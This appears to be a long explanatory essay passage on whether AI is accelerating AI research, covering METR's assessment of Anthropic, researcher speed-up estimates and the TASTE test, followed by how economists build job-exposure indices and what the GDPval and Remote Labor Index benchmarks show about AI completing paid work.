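
Leopold Aschenbrenner considered the same obstacle in 2024 in "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay on the future of AI. The chapter lists limited computing power for experiments, tasks that still need people, and the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms as possible obstacles. Aschenbrenner thought none of these would be enough to definitively slow progress. That seems too confident, because the formula's result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well.

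### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, ending in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

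Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

Much of the public evidence comes from the trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth before then.

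| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or nearly two years' worth in one year. The confidence interval for this estimate covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

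METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change. However, the scores of the newest unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

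The trend could have sped up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration by October to AI, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

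Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, and said this was to avoid speeding up other developers. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be METR's most important finding, but the public has to take it largely on trust.

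METR's record gives some reason for that trust. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey and counting a missing answer as a "no", even though it agreed with the report's conclusion. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research was also close to Anthropic's own. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, a confidential version that METR read gave a central estimate only slightly lower than 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

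Anthropic's safety policy has a further threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic already has. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow from March 2024 to October 2025, a doubling of that rate since then might not meet the threshold.

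### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. The argument uses effective compute, which combines bigger training runs and better algorithms in one number. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as the increase in computing power that the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model. If a model is trained with twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute increases fourfold.

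Training compute did not grow faster than before, so the whole acceleration must have come from better algorithms. If algorithms had previously provided half of all progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra puts this algorithmic speed-up at two to three times. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that labour would have to speed up about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed.

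In an informal Slack poll, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes how well this matches, but METR treats the poll as very loose evidence. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an early 2025 METR study, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points (METR 2026).

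The figure of ten also assumes that Anthropic's computing power for experiments did not grow faster than before. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand it as its researchers sped up. By the formula above, tripling the pace of software progress through labour alone takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If computing power for experiments also triples, three times as much labour is enough. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is different from computing power for experiments, so Tadepalli's objection could be right.

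Anthropic once gave a much higher estimate of what a doubling would take. When its staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would require an improvement roughly ten times as large. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt replied that making researchers 40 times faster would much more than double the pace. Because informed estimates differ this much, Cotra's figure of ten is a rough guess.

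### What the companies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much research their models do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The 46% figure counts only tasks that researchers delegated, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear. It does not mean AI does 46% of OpenAI's research, since people presumably keep the work they expect agents to fail at. The trend is also hard to interpret. Researchers may have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress, or they may have learned which tasks suit an agent.

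Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. The median is $2,400 at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI doesn't have to pay its own list prices, and few other employers would spend that much on each worker, which is another reason to expect AI research to be automated early.

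Anthropic's best-known figure is that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as engineers did in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is the assumption Anthropic warns about.

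A more direct measure is the share of research that AI leads, which for Claude was 26% of the model research work that Anthropic measured in August 2026, by the company's own count. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

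### Can AI tell a good idea from a bad one?

Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

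Newer models have not improved on this. In November, Wang (2026) repeated the test with three of them in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and Astra scored below it. These models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the result fits the pattern that AI is strongest where it can check its answers. However, the test covers only safety research, and people scored 77% on it, which suggests that good judges often disagree.

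Poor judgement matters less when experiments are quick and need little computing power, because an agent that can try a hundred ideas overnight doesn't have to know in advance which one is best. It matters much more when each experiment occupies thousands of chips for weeks, since no company can run many of them. Computing power and judgement are therefore partly substitutes, and a developer short of chips has a greater need for people who can pick the right experiment.

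### Research first, or everything at once?

Cotra expects AI research to be automated first and most other work soon after, as does *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, only much faster and more cheaply. They gave a median forecast of about a year from there to superintelligence, even with no increase in training compute, but with wide margins of error. Cotra's simple extrapolation from METR's findings also leads to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Aschenbrenner expected such systems to solve robotics next and to transform other fields of science within years.

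If AI research is automated before other work, an occupation could look safe until shortly before AI takes it over. An accountant, for example, would see modest improvements in the available tools while most of the change happened inside a few AI companies. Then a far more capable system would go on sale.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research and development explains less of economic growth than people assume, and that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They also think research takes a wider range of skills than abstract reasoning, so an AI able to do all of it could already do a large share of other jobs. On this view, automation would spread through many occupations over several years before AI could run a research laboratory alone.

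The two sides are partly answering different questions. AI research could be the first job that AI takes over and still account for little of the eventual value, since it employs very few people. The two sides do disagree about whether AI can take over research without first acquiring the skills that most other jobs need.

The evidence so far favours the research-first view on timing. Anthropic's progress appears to have roughly doubled in speed before AI had any large effect on employment or GDP. But people are still in charge of the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The TASTE results suggest that AI still lacks judgement, which managers, doctors and lawyers also need. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view.

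AI companies also fund their research by selling AI that does ordinary work. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. With more revenue, companies can buy more computing power. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company may have to automate a good deal of other work before it can afford the computing power to automate its own research.

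Davidson's older forecast combined the two processes. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

### What would happen to a small lead?

The feedback loop determines whether a lead of a few months matters. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart, and neither learns from the other's work. The table shows the gap between them, in doublings of software quality, for the same values of d as before. The first doubling again takes 12 months.

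| d | After the leader's first doubling | After its fourth | After its eighth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Less than 0.1 |

In the top row, the leader's software ends up about seven times as good as its rival's, although the rival is still only six months behind. People who expect AI research to be automated first have this in mind when they say a small lead could become decisive, and it is why many of them want the companies to slow down. In the bottom row, the same six-month lead soon makes almost no difference.

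A lead can grow like this only if the loop is strong, and Davidson thinks it "could go either way". METR's findings convinced Davidson that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderately raised the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of the pace without more computing power rules out the view that a chip shortage stops progress immediately, but the shortage could still matter later. Even without a runaway loop, Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast. China's average lag of seven months would then equal 14 to 21 months of progress at the old rate.

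If Erdil and Barnett are right, a small technical lead should matter much less. The gains would come from running AI in millions of workplaces, which takes chips, electricity, customers and time to adapt. A rival whose model was six months older could still win much of that business with lower prices or more data centres.

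## How do economists estimate which jobs are exposed to AI?

If Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work, it matters which of that work AI can do. Economists estimate each occupation's exposure to AI task by task, from written descriptions of the job. They use descriptions because the US government distinguishes about a thousand occupations, and nobody has tested AI in all of them.

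Most of these estimates start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The edition behind the most widely cited index, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Cashing cheques for patrons is a task of gambling cage workers, for example, and emailing customers to confirm a transaction is a task of online merchants. O\*NET also marks which tasks are core to a job and which are supplemental. An economist rates each task, gives it a weight and adds up the results:

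exposure of an occupation = Σ (weight of task × rating of task)

A sector's exposure is the average exposure of the people who work in it, so banking scores higher than farming because more of its workers have desk jobs. Exposure indices differ mainly in who does the rating and what question the raters answer.

### The forecast that 47% of jobs were at risk

The best-known estimate comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers and robots. It predates today's language models and rated whole occupations instead of tasks. According to slides from the research project Technequality, machine-learning researchers at a seminar labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm to tell the two groups apart using O\*NET's descriptions of the occupations, and applied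 it to 702 occupations.

Frey and Osborne's algorithm gave each occupation a probability of automation, with lower probabilities for jobs that need dexterity in cluttered spaces, creativity or social skill, which they considered the main obstacles for machines. They classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and 47% of American workers were in these occupations. This was not a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. The estimate was also vague about timing, describing the jobs as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two".

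Thirteen years later, no such wave of job losses has occurred, but the high-risk jobs have done worse than the others. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* found that employment grew in every country it studied in the decade after 2012. It grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that US employment from 2019 to 2024 fell on average in high-risk and moderate-risk occupations and rose in low-risk ones, though slides from the Chicago Fed, where Broady works, show large gains and losses within every group.

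Economists could have made much the same prediction without the new method, because they already expected machines to replace routine work, meaning work that follows set procedures. Researchers writing in The Conversation (*Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be lost to robots and artificial intelligence?*) report that this older theory explained US job changes from 2013 to 2018 better than Frey and Osborne's probabilities did. Employment in personal care, which Frey and Osborne rated as high risk, nearly doubled.

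Assumptions about which work would be hard to automate have also become outdated. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, compared the main indices in its research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026). The brief notes that experts in 2013 expected most creative, social and non-routine mental work to remain out of AI's reach. Newer indices rate writing, analysis and reasoning as highly exposed.

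### Matching AI to human abilities

Edward Felten and colleagues began with abilities such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, which O\*NET rates by their importance to each job. According to the ILO, experts assessed AI's progress in applications such as image recognition and language modelling, and online workers then judged how closely each application related to each ability. A job's exposure depends on how much the job relies on the abilities where AI has advanced.

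As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose inductive reasoning scores 0.9 for AI progress and arm-hand steadiness scores 0.1. An accountant whose work is 80% reasoning and 20% steadiness would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a bricklayer with the opposite mix would score 0.26. The real index uses many more abilities. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Felten and colleagues then rescaled the results for 774 occupations so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A score of 1 therefore means that an occupation's exposure is well above average, not that AI can do the whole job.

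Michael Webb's 2020 index uses patents instead of expert opinion. Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. This ties exposure to real inventions, but many patented inventions are never sold, and much of the software behind modern AI is not patented.

### Would AI halve the time?

Eloundou and colleagues asked a more concrete question: could a language model cut the time a task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality? Raters put each task into one of three classes:

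- **E0:** no exposure.
- **E1:** direct exposure, meaning that a chatbot alone would halve the time.
- **E2:** exposure with added software, meaning that a chatbot alone would not be enough but a program built around the model would be.

The paper combines these classes in three ways. For example, an occupation might have ten equally important tasks: three directly exposed, four exposed with added software and three not exposed.

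| Measure | How it treats tasks that need added software | Calculation | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α (alpha) | Ignores them | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.3 |
| β (beta) | Counts them as half | (3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 | 0.5 |
| ζ (zeta) | Counts them in full | (3 + 4) ÷ 10 | 0.7 |

In some of its results, the paper gives core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the three directly exposed tasks were supplemental and the other seven were core, the scores would fall to 0.18, 0.41 and 0.65.

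Suppose a job has a ζ of 0.7 and ten tasks that each take four hours of a 40-hour week. If AI exactly halves the time for seven of them, the worker saves 14 hours, or 35% of the week, so a ζ of 0.7 does not mean that AI could replace seven out of ten workers. With a chatbot alone, the worker would save six hours. The true savings could be larger, because a task counts as exposed only if AI cuts the time it takes by at least half.

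Estimates of exposure depend heavily on the measure used. Based on human ratings, the share of US workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed was 3% under α, 19% under β and 49% under ζ. News reports usually quote the β figures, such as the finding that 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. The half weight in β is a rough allowance for the cost of building software, so β isn't literally a share of tasks.

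The ratings came from the paper's authors, from people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and from GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the human raters did not come from a wide range of occupations and might misjudge work they didn't know. People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks under α. Chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, because each side labelled only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed. They agreed more closely on whole occupations, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

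### From what AI could do to what people use it for

In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which combines the 2023 ratings with records of how people use its Claude models. A task counts as covered if a language model could speed it up and Claude users do it often enough at work. Full automation, where Claude does the task itself, gets full weight. Augmentation, where a person does the task with Claude's help, gets half. The score for a covered task is therefore

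0.5 + 0.5 × (share of use that is automated)

and an occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time they take.

In the ten-task example, suppose people use Claude for four of the seven feasible tasks, automating one and getting help with three. If all ten take equal time, observed exposure is (1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.25.

Anthropic found a wide gap between the tasks that were feasible for language models and what people used Claude for. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Anthropic calls a task feasible whether or not it needs added software, so the 94% is presumably closer to ζ than to β. In office and administrative work, 90% of tasks were feasible. Anthropic had never seen Claude authorise drug refills for a pharmacy, though the 2023 raters considered that task fully exposed.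 Legal limits, the need for special software or the need for a person to check the result can keep people from using a model for a feasible task.

Because augmentation counts as half, the 33% could describe occupations where people use Claude for up to two-thirds of the work, always as an assistant. The figure also leaves out ChatGPT and every other rival. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) say in *Labor market impacts of AI*, the full version of Anthropic's report, that the usage data came from August and November 2025, well before the strongest models of 2026. They add that they made many judgement calls in building the measure, but that different choices barely changed the order of the occupations.

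Observed exposure is better evidence of AI use in a task than a rating alone. But *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) cautions that a score built partly from theoretical ratings is not independent evidence of adoption. Anthropic reports that the raters had judged 97% of the tasks it observed to be feasible. This supports the 2023 ratings, but the support comes from the usage records, not the combined score.

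### Who is most and least exposed?

The newer indices mostly agree about which broad groups are exposed. The ILO made the main indices comparable and measured their correlation with wages. A positive correlation means that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed.

| Index | Most exposed occupational groups | Correlation with wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frey and Osborne | Office support; installation, maintenance and repair | −0.56 |
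| Webb | Business and finance; computing and mathematics; architecture and engineering | 0.27 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Business, finance, computing, mathematics and education | 0.42 |
| Felten and colleagues | Business, finance, computing, mathematics and education | 0.54 |

Eloundou and colleagues found the same pattern across sectors, with high exposure in industries that process information and low exposure in manufacturing, agriculture and mining. Office support is prominent in both the old and new indices, so clerical workers are the group most consistently rated as exposed.

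The indices agree less about single occupations. The table gives examples from the top and bottom of four of them.

| Index | Near the top | Near the bottom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felten and colleagues | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners, actuaries | Dancers, fitness trainers, rebar workers |
| Webb | Clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists | Animal caretakers, food preparation workers, mail carriers |
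| Eloundou and colleagues (β, human ratings) | Survey researchers (84%), writers (83%), interpreters and translators (82%) | Jobs needing little preparation, such as dishwashing (6% on average) |
| Observed exposure | Computer programmers (75%), customer service representatives, data entry keyers (67%) | Cooks, bartenders, lifeguards (all zero) |

The indices can rank the same job very differently. College teachers are near the bottom of Webb's index, but university teachers of English, history and law are near the top of a version of Felten's index that considers only language models. The rankings differ because few AI patents describe teaching, even though lecturers depend heavily on language. Programmers may lead Anthropic's list partly because many of Claude's customers write software. At the other end, 30% of American workers had no observed exposure because their tasks rarely appeared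 in Claude's records.

### Why office workers and not factory workers?

The ranking changed mainly because economists now ask about a different technology. Frey and Osborne looked at robots as well as software, and considered work that follows set procedures the easiest to automate. That put many low-paid jobs at the top. Eloundou and colleagues asked which tasks a model that reads and writes text could speed up. A language model can't tighten a bolt, so most factory tasks scored zero, while work on reports, contracts and spreadsheets scored highly. Better-paid jobs tend to involve more of this work.

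Exposure depends more on the content of the work than on the pay. By the human β ratings, average exposure rises from 6% in occupations that need almost no preparation to 47% in those that typically need a bachelor's degree, then falls to 43% in those that need a master's degree or more. Occupations that people learn through an apprenticeship, mostly manual trades, have a median income of about $56,000, close to that of other mid-level jobs. But their average exposure is only 4%, compared with 26% for the other mid-level jobs.

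Workers with high observed exposure have a similar profile. Before ChatGPT's release, people in the most exposed quarter of occupations earned 47% more than those with no exposure, according to Anthropic. They were also almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, and 16 percentage points more likely to be women.

A low score for factory workers therefore means that a language model without a body would not help them much. Better robots could change that, so the score does not show that their jobs are safe from machines.

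High exposure does not always make a worker vulnerable. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sam Manning and others, who found that workers in exposed occupations often have more savings, more transferable skills and better networks, all of which make it easier to change jobs. They also found smaller groups with high exposure and few of these advantages. A financial analyst and a data entry keyer may have similar scores but very different prospects if they lose their jobs.

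### How quickly do the ratings age?

The 2023 ratings assumed a model that could take in only 2,000 words and had no information about recent events. Today's agents can work through thousands of files. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) keeps the structure of the 2023 scale but rewrites the definition of each class to fit 2026 agents. The old ratings probably understate exposure most in jobs that depend on science and critical thinking. Eloundou and colleagues found these jobs less exposed, but models have since improved greatly at both skills.

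Exposure ratings depend on which model produces them, so updating them takes more than asking a newer model to repeat the exercise. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico had three newer models apply the 2023 scale, and the models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. In some comparisons, the models agreed on only 57% of the ratings. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor article by one of the three, reports that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% depending on which of four models did the rating.

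Some of that range could reflect progress, since GPT-4 was one of the four. But the newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, were of roughly the same generation, so most of their disagreement must come from how each one interprets the scale. The choice of model also changed the results when Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effects on US counties. They found a significant negative effect with one model's ratings and a small positive one with another's.

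Estimates of exposure may be more consistent in how they rank occupations than in how exposed they say each one is. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different scale, based on whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning. It had Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 rate almost 18,000 pairs of occupations and tasks. The models ranked the occupations in nearly the same order, and each scored about 43% of tasks as zero. They differed mainly in how high they scored the rest. The models could share the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove that they are right. It is still a good reason to trust a claim that accountants are more exposed than plumbers over a claim that exactly 19% of workers have half their tasks exposed.

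### Do exposed workers use AI more?

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared exposure indexes with a survey of almost 14,000 American workers conducted between August 2025 and May 2026. For each occupation, they calculated the share of workers who said they used generative AI in their job. They then measured how much of the variation in this share across occupations each index could explain, from 0% for an index unrelated to adoption to 100% for one that predicted it perfectly.

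| Index | Share of variation in adoption explained |
| --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018), an index of suitability for machine learning | 1% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 5% |
| Webb | 23% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 40% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 50% |
| Felten and colleagues | 53% |

The common summary that exposure explains about half of adoption is therefore true only of the best indices. That is still a respectable result, since economists drew up the scores before most of these workers had tried AI. The poor result for α makes sense because by 2025 workers had the software that α leaves out. Felten's index predicts adoption best and is also the most closely related to wages, so part of its success may come from identifying well-paid office jobs, where people have computers and the freedom to experiment.

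Exposure is much less useful for predicting what an individual worker will do. The best indices explain only 8% to 9% of the variation between workers, and even a worker's exact occupation explains less than 18%.

The largest errors involve clerical jobs. Bick and colleagues would have expected 54% of receptionists to use AI based on the ζ scores, but only 8% did. For customer service representatives, the prediction was 61% and the actual figure was 30%. Bick and colleagues suggest that strict procedures, confidential data and limited technical skills keep these workers from using AI more. Special education teachers and chief executives used AI far more than predicted, perhaps because they have more control over how they work. Some of these gaps may be noise, since the analysis included occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

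Customer service representatives are also the second most exposed occupation on Anthropic's list, largely because businesses connect Claude directly to their own software. Both findings can be true, because a survey of employees would miss cases where a company's automated system answers a customer and no employee uses AI. Surveys of workers measure augmentation better than automation, and automation may matter more for this occupation.

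The programs that sort chatbot usage records into tasks usually don't know the user's occupation, so they put too many chats into general categories. For example, a lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper may both be classified as editing documents. Bick and colleagues report that these programs put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in that category, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists the task. They conclude that occupational scores based on chat records, including Anthropic's, are probably inaccurate.

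Cost explains some of the remaining gap between exposure and use. In *Beyond Exposure*, a study of German workers, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that exposure alone explained 14% of the variation in adoption across occupations. A model that also compared the productivity and cost of AI with those of the worker explained almost 60%. The improvement is partly built in, because they inferred the cost of using AI from the adoption they were trying to explain. The idea is still sound, since an employer has little reason to automate a task that a cheap worker already does well.

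### Is a job the sum of its tasks?

Exposure scores assume that each task can be removed from a job without affecting the others. Eloundou and colleagues admitted that an error in this assumption would "largely" invalidate their analysis. Suppose two jobs each consist of ten steps, and AI can do five. In one job these are the first five steps, so a person can take over once and finish the work. In the other they are every second step, so a person has to take the work back and check it five times. Both jobs have an exposure of 0.5, but the first is much easier to automate. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Mert Demirer and others in which AI takes over unbroken chains of steps, as in the first job, and firms combine the remaining steps into new jobs.

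The same exposure score could also accompany higher or lower wages, depending on which tasks AI takes. If AI does a bookkeeper's data entry, the remaining work is more skilled and may pay better. If it does the difficult judgements and leaves the data entry, more people can do the job and wages may fall.

Technology can also eliminate a job without doing any of its tasks. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, whose work disappeared because offices bought computers. An exposure index would have rated them as safe. Low-exposure workers can also face more competition if people leave exposed jobs for theirs. Exposed occupations tend to share skills with many others, so job losses among accountants could affect auditing and compliance.

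The task lists may be wrong outside the United States, because O\*NET describes American jobs and the same job title can involve different tasks elsewhere, especially in poorer countries. O\*NET also has no separate category for the data workers who help train AI systems.

### Exposure and demand

Exposure scores leave out demand, which is their most serious limitation for anyone worried about jobs. In the ten-task example, AI with the right software saved 35% of the worker's time, so each unit of output needs only 65% as much labour. If customers buy the same amount, the employer needs 35% fewer hours of work. But if the price also falls by 35% and customers spend the same total, they buy about 54% more (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54), and the hours don't change. If they spend more in total, employment rises.

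Employment could grow in one occupation and shrink in another with the same exposure, because demand responds differently to lower prices. If software and payroll services became cheaper, a company might well order more software, but it wouldn't run its payroll more often. Higher demand is unlikely to preserve jobs in an occupation if AI can do nearly everything in it, because AI would do most of the extra work.

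Official employment projections do try to account for demand, and they are only weakly related to exposure. Anthropic compared its observed exposure scores with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of exposure. At that rate, an occupation as exposed as computer programming would grow about 4.5 percentage points less over the ten years than one with no exposure. The 2023 β scores alone did not correlate with the projections. However, the bureau published its projections in 2025, before the models of 2026 existed.

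## How much paid work can AI complete on its own?

Exposure scores are based on job descriptions, but researchers can also give an AI system work that a professional has already done and compare the results. The two best-known tests that do this, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), seem to give conflicting results. In 2025, experts preferred GPT-5's work to a professional's on 39% of GDPval tasks, but GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of RLI projects.

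### How the two tests work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations, including film editors, compliance officers and real estate agents. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Each task consists of a written request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

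For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which. They may sometimes have guessed which was the AI's, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In a 2026 update, the top model reached about 74%. Artificial Analysis' newer version of the test, GDPval-AA, ranks models against one another, so its scores can't show whether that figure has risen.

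The RLI comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects took over 6,000 hours in total and are worth $143,991. Half took more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole project. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The July scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

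| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives an earlier score for Fable 5, 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report. The current score matches 38 successes in 240 projects, so the evaluators presumably finished the rest later.

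Small differences in the table mean little, since Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only one project apart. But the jump to 41.3%, or about 99 projects, is too large to dismiss. Astra completed only 20.8% of the projects even though it scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can learn an unfamiliar game faster than people do and still fail about four out of five freelance projects.

### Why the scores differ

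GDPval gives the AI more guidance than RLI does. Its requests explain where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. RLI briefs also contain enough information to complete the project, but they come from real commissions, where the freelancer would have known how to do the work.
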